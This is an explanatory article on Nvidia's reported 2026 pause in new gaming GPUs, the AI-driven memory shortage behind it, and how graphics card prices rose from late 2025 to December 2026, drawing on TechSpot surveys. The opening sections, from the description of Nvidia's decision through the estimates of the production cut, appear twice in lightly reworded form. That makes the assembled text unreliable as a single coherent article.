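# Nvidia's 2026 gaming GPU pause: what happened to graphics card prices and PC gamers

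## What Nvidia decided and how a graphics card gets its price

Nvidia's 2026 gaming GPU pause is the American chip designer's reported decision to release no new graphics chip for gamers in 2026 and to make fewer of its existing ones. Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu broke the story on 5 February 2026 in The Information's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*. They attributed the decision to a worldwide shortage of memory chips caused by the boom in artificial intelligence (AI).

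A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that computes the picture in a game. A graphics card is the finished product, a board that plugs into a desktop PC and carries the GPU, memory and cooling. Nvidia sells its gaming GPUs under the name GeForce. The current generation, the RTX 50 series, came out in 2025 and runs from the RTX 5050 to the RTX 5090. In the past, Nvidia released a new generation about every two years, usually with a refresh in between that added improved cards named Super.

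### The February report and Nvidia's replies

Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter told Ma and Liu that 2026 would be the first year in three decades without a new Nvidia gaming GPU. TrendForce (2026) summarised the rest of their article in *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness*, reporting that Nvidia was scaling back production of the RTX 50 series, had put off the planned refresh, and would probably miss its target of mass-producing the next generation, the RTX 60 series, by late 2027.

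The evidence for the production cut is weaker than the evidence for the missing launch. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) reports that one of The Information's sources confirmed the cut, and TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) notes that there was no figure for its size.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied any of this. "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained," the company told Straw (2026), in *Nvidia Won't Release A New Graphics Card This Year*, adding that it was still shipping every GeForce model and working with suppliers to get as much memory as possible. It did not say how many of each model it was shipping. Nvidia had given much the same answer in January, when rumours spread that two RTX 50 models had been discontinued. HWCooling's *Nvidia to cut GPU production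 by 20%* pointed out then that Nvidia denied dropping any model but did not say whether volumes had changed. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* prefaced its account with the caveat that Nvidia had not officially confirmed a policy of launching nothing in 2026.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, discussed the shortage with analysts on 25 February 2026, when the company published its results for the quarter that ended in January. She said memory supply would hold the gaming business back beyond the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which began at the end of January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). When an investor asked whether gaming could still grow over the year, she replied that "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight" and that it was too early to know, according to TechSpot. Nvidia has therefore confirmed the shortage and its effect on gaming, but not the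 decision to skip a year of launches.

Nvidia (2026) reported record gaming revenue of $16.0 billion for fiscal 2026, up 41% from the year before, out of total revenue of $215.9 billion. Gaming revenue in the last quarter was $3.7 billion, up 47% from a year earlier but down 13% from the previous quarter. Nvidia attributed the drop to distributors' and shops' stock returning to normal after strong holiday sales.

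Those were the last gaming figures Nvidia published, because in May 2026 it stopped reporting graphics card sales separately (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment*). Gaming is now part of a segment called Edge Computing. Our World in Data (2026) compared this segment with eight quarters of older accounts and found that it equals the former gaming, workstation, automotive and remaining smaller lines combined.

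| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Gaming | Edge Computing, or the same businesses before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $4.3bn | about $5.8bn |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $3.7bn | about $5.8bn |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | not published | $6.4bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | not published | about $7.2bn |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | not published | $8.2bn |

(The amounts marked "about" follow from the growth rates that Nvidia gave.)

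The accounts don't support reading the last column as a recovery in gaming. Gaming made up roughly three quarters of these businesses' sales in the October 2025 quarter and under two thirds in the next one, because sales of workstation products rose by 74% in three months. In May, according to Wccftech, Nvidia credited the growth of Edge Computing to workstation demand and said that slower demand for consumer PCs had offset part of it. The August results did not mention GeForce or gaming (Andreadis, 2026, *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*). In the November release, Nvidia named GeForce as one of the platforms for its new image software, DLSS 5, but again gave no gaming figure (Hartware, 2026, *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027*).

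Nvidia's accounts allow only an upper limit on gaming's share of sales. Data centres brought in about 93% of sales in the October 2026 quarter, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026), so gaming made up no more than about 7%, and surely a good deal less. Even a separate figure for gaming revenue would not show how many cards Nvidia sold, since revenue can rise on fewer cards if each one costs more.

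### How large the cut was

The highest estimate of the cut, 30 to 40%, is also the oldest. It comes from Board Channels, a Chinese forum for people in the hardware trade, where a post in late 2025 compared planned RTX 50 output for the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. The post, as reproduced by eTeknix, warned that the information was unconfirmed and might be wrong. Benchlife, a Hong Kong hardware site, then repeated the rumour and supported it with statements from card makers about two models, the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti. heise's *GeForce graphics cards*, which traces these reports, describes Benchlife as usually well informed. But the card makers' statements were about which models would be affected, and the percentage still comes from the forum post.

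In January 2026 a leaker who posts as MEGAsizeGPU gave a lower figure, citing sources who said Nvidia had already cut its supply of GPUs to card makers by 15 to 20%. HWCooling called the leaker fairly reliable, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* (2026) reported the same claim. The figure excludes the Founders Edition cards that Nvidia sells under its own name, but other companies make most of the cards on the market.

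Board Channels reported another cut in November. According to the post, Nvidia had told card makers they would get 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November 2026 through January 2027. TechPowerUp covered the post on 25 November in *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay*. The post dealt only with China, but TechPowerUp thought other regions might follow because Nvidia had extended such policies before.

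None of these numbers comes from Nvidia or from a count of cards. They should not be added up, because the first is planned production compared with the year before, the second is a fall in deliveries that had already happened, and the third covers three months in one country. I would read them all cautiously, but put more trust in the drop of around a fifth in deliveries at the start of 2026, which has a named (if pseudonymous) source and a clear meaning, than in the 40%, which was the top end of a forecast that nobody has since checked in public.

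## What Nvidia decided and how a graphics card gets its price

Nvidia's 2026 gaming GPU pause is the American chip designer's reported decision to release no new graphics chip for gamers in 2026 and to make fewer of its existing ones. Wayne Ma and Qianer Liu broke the story on 5 February 2026 in The Information's *Nvidia to Delay New Gaming Chip Due to Memory Chip Shortage*. They attributed the decision to a worldwide shortage of memory chips caused by the boom in artificial intelligence (AI).

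A GPU (graphics processing unit) is the chip that computes the picture in a game. A graphics card is the finished product, a board with the GPU, memory and cooling that plugs into a desktop PC. Nvidia sells its gaming GPUs under the name GeForce. The current generation, the RTX 50 series, came out in 2025 and runs from the RTX 5050 to the RTX 5090. In the past, Nvidia released a new generation about every two years, usually with a refresh in between, a set of improved cards it calls Super.

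### The February report and Nvidia's replies

Two unnamed people with direct knowledge of the matter told Ma and Liu that 2026 would be the first year in three decades without a new Nvidia gaming GPU. *NVIDIA Reportedly Plans No New Gaming GPU in 2026 Amid Memory Tightness* (TrendForce, 2026) summarised the rest of their article, which said that Nvidia was scaling back production of the RTX 50 series, had put off the planned refresh, and would probably miss its target of mass-producing the next generation, the RTX 60 series, by late 2027.

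The evidence for the production cut is weaker than the evidence for the missing launch. PC Gamer's *Nvidia reportedly won't release any new RTX graphics cards this year* (2026) says that one of The Information's sources confirmed the cut. TechRadar's *Nvidia might not have any new gaming GPUs in 2026* (2026) points out that The Information gave no figure for its size.

Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Straw (2026), in *Nvidia Won't Release A New Graphics Card This Year*, quoted the company as saying, "Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong, and memory supply is constrained." Nvidia added that it was still shipping every GeForce model and working with suppliers to get as much memory as possible, but it did not say how many of each model it was shipping. It had replied in much the same way in January, when rumours spread that two RTX 50 models had been discontinued. HWCooling's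 *Nvidia to cut GPU production by 20%* noted then that Nvidia denied dropping any model but did not say whether volumes had changed. The FPS Review's *No New RTX Gaming GPUs in 2026* opens with the caveat that Nvidia had not officially confirmed a policy of launching nothing in 2026.

Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, went somewhat further on 25 February, when the company published its results for the quarter that ended in January. She told analysts that memory supply would hold the gaming business back beyond the first quarter of fiscal 2027, which began at the end of January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. When an investor asked whether gaming could still grow over the year, Kress replied that "for a couple quarters, it is going to be very tight" and that it was too early to know, according to TechSpot. Nvidia has therefore publicly confirmed the shortage and its effect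 on gaming, but not the decision to skip a year of launches.

Nvidia (2026) reported record gaming revenue of $16.0 billion for fiscal 2026, up 41% from the year before, out of a company total of $215.9 billion. In the last quarter of that year, gaming brought in $3.7 billion, 47% more than a year earlier but 13% less than in the previous quarter. Nvidia attributed the drop to distributors and shops holding less stock after strong holiday sales.

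Those were the last gaming figures Nvidia published, because in May 2026 it stopped reporting graphics card sales separately (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia no longer reports gaming GPU sales as a separate segment*). It now includes gaming in a segment called Edge Computing. Our World in Data (2026) compared this segment with eight quarters of older accounts and found that it equals the former gaming, workstation, automotive and remaining smaller lines combined.

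| Quarter ending | Total revenue | Gaming | Edge Computing, or the same businesses before May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $57.0bn | $4.3bn | about $5.8bn |
| January 2026 | $68.1bn | $3.7bn | about $5.8bn |
| April 2026 | $81.6bn | not published | $6.4bn |
| July 2026 | $96.2bn | not published | about $7.2bn |
| October 2026 | $115.8bn | not published | $8.2bn |

(The amounts marked "about" follow from growth rates that Nvidia gave.)

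Nvidia's accounts don't support reading the last column as a recovery in gaming. Gaming made up roughly three quarters of these businesses in the October 2025 quarter and under two thirds in the next one, because sales of workstation products rose 74% in three months. In May Nvidia credited the growth of Edge Computing to workstation demand and said that slower demand for consumer PCs had offset part of it, according to Wccftech. Nvidia's August results did not mention GeForce or gaming, as Andreadis (2026) noted in *NVIDIA's Q2 2027 financial report doesn't mention GeForce RTX or Gaming*. In November Nvidia named GeForce as one of the platforms for its new image software, DLSS 5, but again gave no gaming figure, according to the release reprinted in Hartware's *NVIDIA Announces Financial Results for Third Quarter Fiscal 2027* (2026).

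Nvidia's accounts allow only an upper limit on gaming's share of sales. In *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, Blackwood (2026) puts data centres at about 93% of Nvidia's sales in the October 2026 quarter, so gaming made up at most about 7%, and almost certainly a good deal less. Even a gaming revenue figure would not show how many cards Nvidia sold, since revenue can rise on fewer cards if each one costs more.

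### How large the cut was

The highest estimate, 30 to 40%, is also the oldest. It comes from a late 2025 post on Board Channels, a Chinese hardware-trade forum, that compared planned RTX 50 output for the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025. eTeknix reproduced the poster's warning that the information was unconfirmed and might be wrong. Benchlife, a Hong Kong hardware site, then picked up the rumour and backed it with statements from card makers that the RTX 5070 Ti and the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti would be affected. heise's *GeForce graphics cards*, which traces this chain, rates Benchlife as usually well informed. But the card makers' statements were about which models would be affected, so the forum post is still the source of the percentage.

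In January 2026, a leaker who posts as MEGAsizeGPU gave a lower figure, citing sources who said Nvidia had already cut its GPU supply to card makers by 15 to 20%. HWCooling considered the leaker fairly reliable, and TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* (2026) carried the same claim. The estimate leaves out the Founders Edition cards that Nvidia sells under its own name, but other companies make most of the cards on the market.

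In November, another Board Channels post described a further cut. According to the post, Nvidia had told card makers they would get 20 to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November 2026 through January 2027. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Cuts RTX 50-Series Supply as RTX 60-Series Faces Possible Delay* covered the post on 25 November. The post dealt only with China, but TechPowerUp thought other regions might follow because Nvidia had extended such policies before.

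None of these numbers comes from Nvidia or from a count of cards, and they shouldn't be added together because they measure different things. The 30 to 40% was a planned cut in production from the year before. MEGAsizeGPU was describing deliveries that had already fallen, and the November figure covers three months in one country. The safest estimate is probably a drop of about a fifth in deliveries at the start of 2026. The 40% was the top end of a forecast that nobody has since checked publicly.

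### Why memory ran short and AI chips came first

Every graphics card has its own memory, or VRAM, which holds the textures and other data the GPU needs while a game runs. VRAM is measured in gigabytes (GB), and a card with too little stutters or shows coarser images in demanding games. Most RTX 50 cards use GDDR7, the newest generation of graphics memory, while AMD's current cards use the older GDDR6. Both are types of DRAM, the working memory of nearly every computer and phone. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate DRAM production.

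AI data centres need huge amounts of DRAM. Their accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, mostly use a different type of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory. But the same three companies make it, and when they move capacity to AI customers, they have less for everyone else.

Memory makers could in principle produce more, but in late 2025 they were refusing to because they feared being left with unsold stock, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Slash GeForce RTX 50 GPU Production*. SK Hynix expected the shortage to last more than a year and perhaps not ease until 2028. All three companies plan new plants, as PC Gamer noted, but these will take years to open.

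Nvidia buys memory for both gaming cards and AI products, so it had to decide which would go short. Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly won't release new graphics cards this year* (2026), citing The Information, says gaming GPUs brought in 35% of Nvidia's revenue in the first nine months of 2022 and only around 8% in the same period of 2025. Gaming's share fell because AI sales grew faster, even though gaming sales were at a record in dollars. AI was also more profitable. The segment that includes AI chips had an operating margin of about 65%, against roughly 40% for the segment that includes gaming GPUs. These segment averages don't give the profit on any particular card, but the gap is wide enough that AI's priority over gaming is hard to dispute.

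heise drew the blunter conclusion that a company of Nvidia's size should have had the market power to secure enough graphics memory, and that it had little interest in doing so. That seems fair as far as it goes. The shortage limits how much Nvidia can build in total, and the division between gamers and data centres is Nvidia's own choice.

Chip manufacturing capacity was scarce as well as memory. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's GPUs, has limited capacity, and any silicon wafer it uses for gaming chips is unavailable for AI chips. By November this had become a bigger factor. Taiwan's Commercial Times, as summarised by TechPowerUp, reported waits of 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 AI hardware, and industry sources expected the wafers freed by the latest gaming cut to go to data centre chips. If that is right, cheaper memory alone would not bring gaming output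 back.

A less familiar explanation is that Nvidia cut output partly because it expected to sell fewer cards. Expensive memory raises the price of a whole PC, so fewer people build one and fewer need a graphics card. HotHardware suggested that Nvidia, like the memory makers, wanted to avoid unsold stock, and the Board Channels post on the 30 to 40% cut mentioned keeping supply and demand in balance. Nvidia's own remarks fit both explanations, since it described strong demand in February and slower demand for consumer PCs in May. A cut that only follows falling demand would not necessarily raise card prices.

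### From the memory maker to the shop

Nvidia does not make most of the graphics cards that use its chips. It sells GPUs to board partners, companies such as Asus, MSI and Gigabyte that build the finished cards. It normally supplies the GPU and its memory together at one price, called a GPU and memory bundle. The board partner adds the circuit board, the cooler and its own margin, then sells the card to a distributor, which sells it to shops.

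The bundle gives Nvidia a large influence on what a card costs. Late in 2025, rumours spread that Nvidia would stop supplying memory and board partners would have to find their own. In January, the leaker MEGAsizeGPU reported that this had not happened, at least for the partners their sources knew about. HWCooling considered Nvidia's memory supply critical because board partners are small buyers that could not get memory at anywhere near a reasonable price by themselves.

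Memory's share of the bundle's cost depends on the card. In July, *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 50 SUPER GPUs Have Reportedly Arrived At AIBs* (Khan, 2026) put the price of one 3 GB GDDR7 chip at $60 to $70. At that price, the four chips in a 12 GB card would cost $240 to $280, not including the GPU, board or cooler.

When memory prices rise, Nvidia can keep the bundle price the same and accept a smaller profit. Wccftech reported in January that it was doing this, under the headline *NVIDIA Is Absorbing Memory Costs to Protect Gamers "For Now"* (reposted by NewMaxx, 2026). Once Nvidia raises the bundle price, each company further down the supply chain has to absorb the increase or pass it on. Companies that set their markup as a percentage will raise their prices by more than their costs rose. For example, with a 10% markup at each of three stages, a $50 rise in the bundle price adds about $67 to the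 shop price, before sales tax.

All of this takes months. According to heise, a wafer goes through several thousand production steps over several weeks. The chips and cards then have to be shipped. Existing stock adds to the delay, because Nvidia, the board partner, the distributor and the shop may each hold parts or cards from before a price increase. If a memory maker raises its price in January, the first cards with the more expensive memory might not reach shops until spring.

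A shop that expects its next delivery to be small or expensive can raise the price of the cards it already has before its own costs rise. So a price jump in the week of 5 February could have come from worry about a shortage, or from the cost of memory that Nvidia had bought months before. A production cut decided that week could not yet have reduced the number of cards in shops. Nvidia had reportedly made its decisions before the news came out anyway, putting off the refresh in December 2025 and cutting deliveries to board partners by January.

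The usual baseline for these price changes is the MSRP, the retail price in US dollars that the maker suggested at launch. Board partners and shops don't have to follow it. Because it stays the same when costs change, it is useful for measuring how far a card's price has moved, but it is a poor guide to what the card costs to make a year later.

### Whether the pause held

By 1 December 2026, Nvidia had released neither the Super refresh nor the RTX 60 series for desktop PCs, and leakers still disagreed on whether the RTX 60 would come in late 2027 or in 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*.

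Nvidia did expand its GeForce laptop range in April, when it announced a 12 GB version of the RTX 5070 Laptop GPU in a post about a driver update, with laptops due around June. The existing version has four 2 GB memory chips and the new one has four 3 GB chips, according to The FPS Review's *NVIDIA Officially Launches RTX 5070 Laptop GPU 12GB Configuration, Ships June-ish* (2026). Both use the GB206 GPU, and Nvidia confirmed to Club386, for *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5070 laptop GPU now has 12GB of VRAM*, that only the memory differs. The Information's wording concerned a new graphics chip, so this version is not an exception to the pause.

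HotHardware's *NVIDIA Adds 12GB RTX 5070 Laptop GPU to Address Memory Supply Constraints* quoted a statement in which Nvidia presented the new version as a response to constrained supply, even though it uses more memory than the older one. Its 3 GB chips are a separate product from the 2 GB chips in the older version, so laptop makers gained a second source of supply, though not a cheap one. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has quietly announced the 12 GB RTX 5070 mobile* quoted the laptop seller XMG telling readers that it expected memory prices to push the 12 GB version very close to the price of the faster RTX 5070 Ti.

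RTX Spark is harder to classify. By November, Asus, Dell, HP, Lenovo, Microsoft and MSI were shipping Windows laptops under that Nvidia brand, and Nvidia listed it beside the RTX 50 series as a platform for DLSS 5 in games. The laptops can evidently play games, but Nvidia does not sell them as GeForce products, and RTX Spark is not available as a desktop graphics card. For desktop PCs, card makers were steering distributors towards the RTX 30 series, which is two generations old, as RTX 50 stock ran out in November.

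## Retail prices from November 2025 to December 2026

In November 2025 most current graphics cards sold at or slightly below MSRP. By October 2026 they cost 44% more than MSRP on average, excluding the RTX 5090, which had risen the most. Prices rose by 15% between November and February, hardly moved for the next five months, and then jumped in August, September and October.

The hardware site TechSpot (2026) has the fullest record of these prices, from repeated surveys in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands, Poland, Australia, India, the Philippines and Brazil. The reviewers who compile the surveys also present them on their YouTube channel, Hardware Unboxed.

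### How TechSpot measures prices

TechSpot records the lowest price for a new version of each card in each country, using local price comparison sites and checking that a shop has the card in stock at that price. In August, after some readers had misunderstood this, TechSpot stressed that its prices are not averages. The cheapest version is usually a plain model, and premium versions with bigger coolers cost more.

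The lowest price can also jump when the cheapest shop sells out, even if no shop has changed its price. Averaging over fourteen cards and ten countries smooths out most of these jumps, but a single entry in the lists is less reliable than the totals.

The totals appear to be plain averages, since the August increases of the eight GeForce cards average 19%, the same figure TechSpot gives for GeForce as a whole. An unpopular card therefore counts as much as a bestseller, and the Philippines as much as the United States. The surveys measure changes in shop prices, not how much more gamers spent.

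Official local launch prices don't share a common baseline, so TechSpot compares countries using what it calls the true MSRP, which is the US price converted to local currency plus local sales tax. Nvidia advertised the RTX 5070 Ti at $750 in the United States and lists it at €880 on its German site. At the exchange rate TechSpot used in April, $750 was about €640, or about €760 with Germany's 19% sales tax. The cheapest RTX 5070 Ti in Germany cost €910 at the time, 3% above the official price and 20% above the true MSRP. German shops had sold the card for €750 in November, so €760 looks like the more realistic baseline.

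The true MSRP is still a rough benchmark. It assumes the American launch price is right everywhere and adjusts for no local costs except tax. It also depends on the exchange rate, so a card can look cheaper against it just because the local currency has weakened. TechSpot left Brazil out of its April ranking of countries because it could not work out how much Brazilian import taxes add to the price.

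### From the first rise to the autumn surge

| Survey | Average change since the previous survey | Above true MSRP, all cards | Above true MSRP, without the RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | +15% | – | – |
| April 2026 | 0% | 16% | – |
| July 2026 | +2% | 16% | 10% |
| August 2026 | +15% | – | 28% |
| September 2026 | +7% | – | – |
| October 2026 | +10% (11% with the RTX 5090) | – | 44% |

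The first price rise moved most GeForce cards up by about one price class. A buyer with $1,000 could get an RTX 5080 in November but only an RTX 5070 Ti in February. Over those three months, prices rose by an average of 19% for GeForce cards and 10% for AMD's four competing Radeon cards. They rose more for DDR5, the main memory of current PCs (around 40%), and for solid-state drives (more than 70%).

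Over the next five months the average rose by only 2%, all of it between April and July, and TechSpot found prices essentially flat when it excluded the RTX 5090. The average then rose by 15%, 7% and 10% in three successive months, which compounds to an increase of about 35% since July (1.15 × 1.07 × 1.10 ≈ 1.35). TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), published on 2 November, gives the same figure. The Chinese games site 3DM reported the details of the October survey in *看不到一点降价希望* (2026).

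A card that cost $100 in November 2025 and followed the average price change would have cost $115 in February 2026, $117 in July, $135 in August, $144 in September and $159 in October. These figures are approximate because each step uses a rounded average.

### Averages, medians and the RTX 5090

The RTX 5090 distorts any average that includes it. In July it was priced 94% above its true MSRP, which raised the average markup across all fourteen cards from 10% to 16%. TechSpot later reported only the average without it, because it considered such an expensive card hardly a gaming product any more.

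July's 16% average includes the RTX 5090 and August's 28% does not, so comparing them understates the rise, at 12 percentage points. Without the card in either month, the average rose 18 points. With it in both, the August average is about 36%, a rise of about 20 points.

The 35% increase since July has a milder form of the same weakness. August's increase is 15% with or without the RTX 5090, but the 10% for October excludes the card, and the 7% for September may include it. If October's figure were the 11% that includes the card, the total would be 37%. Without the RTX 5090, average prices were 10% above true MSRP in July and 44% above it in October, which implies a rise of only about 31%. 3DM's *Hardware Unboxed：显卡低价库存三个月平均涨约35%* (2026) confirms that the 44% accounts for exchange rates and local taxes. For an ordinary gaming card, "about a third" is therefore a safer summary of the three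 months than 35%.

The measured price increase also depends on whether one uses the lowest price or the median. Club386's *Average Nvidia GeForce RTX 50 GPU prices rise by up to 39%* (2026) used median prices that Tom's Hardware had collected at Newegg, a large American online shop. The median RTX 5070 cost about $900 in August, 64% above its MSRP, while the cheapest one TechSpot could find in the United States cost $800, or 46% above MSRP.

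The two measures are much closer on how fast the RTX 5070's price rose. Its median went up by 36% from June to August, and its lowest price by 33% from July to August. For the RTX 5080, however, the median rose by only 3% while the lowest price rose by 24%. That could happen if cheap offers disappeared while the prices of expensive ones didn't change. But the lowest American price, $1,550, was also higher than Newegg's median of about $1,500, which is impossible if both figures come from the same offers on the same day. Prices changed quickly in August, so a difference of a week or two in when the figures were collected may explain much of the gap.

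*Grafikkarten-Preise*, by Vecellio del Monego, found a similar gap in Germany at the end of July. Prices for the RTX 5090 started at €4,250, while the median new offer was above €5,000. A buyer who wants a particular model or shop will probably pay noticeably more than TechSpot's prices.

### Why prices stood still until July

In February TechSpot expected prices to rise again rather than plateau, as shops replaced cards they had bought months earlier with more expensive ones. Replacing them took much longer than expected because the old cards did not sell.

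By April, demand had "fallen through the floor", according to TechSpot, which talked to retailers in Australia, its home market, and looked at sales data from shops that publish it. Much of the stock was left over from earlier months, and shops kept basing its prices on what they had originally paid.

TechSpot found that weak demand was not leading to the usual discounts in 2026. Card makers normally offer shops rebates and other incentives, which the shops use to cut prices on models that aren't selling. But new deliveries cost as much as the old ones or more, so shops had little reason to sell old stock at a discount and then restock at a higher cost. They also had little reason to raise prices while the old stock lasted.

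The flat average also hides differences between countries and between models. From February to April, prices rose 5% in the United States but fell about 5% in Australia and Germany. From April to July, prices fell 4% for the RTX 5060 and 5% for the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti, but rose 12% for the RTX 5090.

DDR5 prices more than quadrupled in the eight months to July, while graphics cards other than the RTX 5090 were selling for 10% above true MSRP. Graphics memory is a different product with its own contracts and makes up only part of a card's cost, so card prices were never likely to rise as much as DDR5 prices. Still, the size of the gap suggests that shops were selling cards at prices that no longer matched the cost of making new ones.

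### Why prices jumped in August

In its July survey, TechSpot reported rumours that Nvidia had raised the price of its GPU and memory bundles, reportedly because both GDDR6 and GDDR7 had become more expensive. Retailers told TechSpot directly that a 16 GB GeForce card now cost them 10 to 15% more than a few weeks earlier, with smaller increases for cards with less memory. Some board partners were warning of further increases that could eventually reach 40%. Little of this had shown up in shop prices yet.

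On 27 July 2026, Günsch, in *Stimmen aus China*, described what appeared to be price lists from the board partners MSI and Colorful for wholesalers in China, with some cards up to 20% more expensive. MSI's smallest increases, around 8%, had come within a single week. Three days later, Khullar (2026), in *Nvidia's fastest graphics cards get US price increase at Best Buy, Amazon*, reported higher prices at two of the largest American retailers. One premium Asus version of the RTX 5080 now cost more than the $1,999 MSRP of the RTX 5090. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blamed a lack of summer discounts as well as rising VRAM costs.

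TechSpot's August survey recorded price rises since July of 19% for GeForce cards and 11% for Radeon cards. This matched what TechSpot had heard at the end of July, that Nvidia's cards would go up by much more than AMD's.

This sequence is good evidence that higher bundle prices set off the surge. Retailers described the increase before it reached their customers, and it then appeared in wholesale lists and later in shop prices. But Nvidia doesn't publish its bundle prices, so it isn't known how much of the increase came from Nvidia and how much from its board partners.

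The speed is more surprising, since only about six weeks separated the July and August surveys. But a new bundle price reaches shops sooner than a change in memory costs does, because it applies to parts Nvidia has already bought. Shops may also have marked up their existing stock.

Some companies may have done more than pass on their costs. If every company in the chain had kept its percentage markup, a 10 to 15% rise in what shops paid would have raised shop prices by the same percentage. GeForce card prices rose by 19%, including those of 8 GB models for which retailers had reported smaller increases. The further increases that board partners had threatened may have arrived at once, or someone in the chain may have taken a larger margin. In February, TechSpot wrote about the first rise that it could not rule out price gouging on cards that were already made.

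### Whether the pause raised prices

The Information published its story on 5 February, after most of the first price rise had happened, and average prices hardly moved for the next five months. The news itself therefore probably did not make graphics cards more expensive. Any nervous buying it caused was too small or too brief to show in TechSpot's averages.

Deliveries had reportedly fallen by January, so the production cut and the expectation of it could both have contributed to the price rise before February. The price of the RTX 5070 Ti supports this. It rose by 25% between November and February, against 14% for the RTX 5070, and retailers told TechSpot that they were getting very few new deliveries of the Ti.

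The plateau also doesn't prove that supply was plentiful. If Nvidia delivers a fifth fewer cards and gamers also buy a fifth fewer, prices may not change. Without the cut, the same weak demand might have left shops with so much stock that they had to lower their prices, but price data alone can't show whether that would have happened.

AMD provides a rough comparison, because TechSpot saw no sign in the February prices that AMD had cut its supply to a similar extent. GeForce cards rose by 19% up to February and again by 19% in August, while Radeon cards rose by 10% and 11%. A market-wide cause, most likely the cost of memory, must therefore explain a good part of both increases. The remaining eight or nine points reflect causes particular to Nvidia, which include the production cut but also differences between the two companies' graphics memory and profit margins. If gamers who gave up on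 Nvidia bought Radeon cards instead, they would have pushed AMD's prices up too, and the comparison would understate the effect of the cut.

The effect of Nvidia's missing launches is even harder to see in the price figures. New cards might have forced shops to discount the old ones, but without a launch there is no date around which to look for a price change.

### Why Americans and Canadians paid more than Australians

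American buyers usually get the lowest graphics card prices in the world, but in April theirs were the highest of the nine countries TechSpot ranked, averaging 22% above true MSRP. Wccftech's *Australia Buyers Pay Just 9.5% More For GPUs* (2026) contrasted this with Australia, where the average markup was less than half as large. By July, Canada had become the most expensive country, closely followed by the United States and the United Kingdom, while Australian prices had dropped slightly below true MSRP.

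TechSpot's April ranking included the RTX 5090, but its July ranking did not. Without that card, Australian prices were probably only about 3% above true MSRP in April, so this change accounts for more than half of the apparent drop in Australia.

The following table excludes the RTX 5090. The October figures are as published, and the others are calculated from TechSpot's lists of lowest prices at fixed exchange rates.

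| Average distance from true MSRP, without the RTX 5090 | Nov 2025 | Feb 2026 | Jul 2026 | Aug 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −4% | +13% | +18% | +35% | +58% |
| Germany | −5% | +15% | +8% | +25% | +45% |
| Australia | +1% | +7% | −2% | +16% | – |

In November 2025, graphics cards were cheaper relative to MSRP in the United States than in Australia, and in February 2026 they were still slightly cheaper than in Germany. American cards became relatively expensive between February and July, when prices fell back in most of the world, including Germany and Australia, but kept rising in the United States.

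TechSpot attributed the smaller price rises in some countries to large stocks imported before costs went up, which shops could keep selling at the old prices. In February it gave the RTX 5060 Ti in Australia as an example. Shops there seemed well stocked, and the price of the 16 GB version had risen by only 5% since November, compared with 25% in the United States.

August's price changes fit this explanation. Australia should have lost some of its advantage once shops had to restock at the new prices, and its prices rose about 18% that month, compared with 15% in the US. But Australian cards were still only about 16% above true MSRP, less than half the American figure, so either the old stock had not run out or something besides stock was keeping American prices high. Import duties, shipping costs and distributors' margins all differ between countries, and TechSpot's method can't separate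 their effects. In its July survey, TechSpot gave no particular reason for Canada's position.

Stock can't be the whole explanation elsewhere either. The same cost increase affected every country in August, yet shop prices (again excluding the RTX 5090) rose by about 31% in India and only about 7% in the Philippines. In October, 3DM reported that prices were above true MSRP by 58.3% in Canada, 57.6% in the United States, 45.3% in Germany and 43.1% in Poland. By then, even buyers in Germany and Poland were paying more above MSRP than Americans had in August.

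### November and the start of December

At the end of October, Funk (2026) reported in *AMD Radeon GPU Prices May Spike Again Next Month* that AMD might raise prices again in November to pass on higher costs. Two days later, TechSpot warned that the worst might be yet to come.

Most GeForce cards did not get more expensive in November, at least in Germany. WinFuture's *Langsamer Tod der RTX-50-Serie* (2026) reported that prices had fallen slightly by 25 November. On 30 November, Westphal's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2026) reported that the RTX 5090 had dropped from over €8,000 to under €7,200, and that the RTX 5080, RTX 5060 Ti and RTX 5060 were also somewhat cheaper. The RTX 5070 and RTX 5070 Ti stayed at their high prices. Westphal saw no change in the trend of Radeon prices, so AMD's cards had not followed the fall in GeForce prices, but this doesn't show whether the reported November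 increase took effect.

Westphal tentatively suggested that shops were trying somewhat lower prices because hardly anyone was still buying at the extreme ones. That is plausible for the RTX 5090, whose lowest German price had risen from €5,640 to €8,000 in a single month. If so, prices fell because of a lack of demand, without any improvement in supply.

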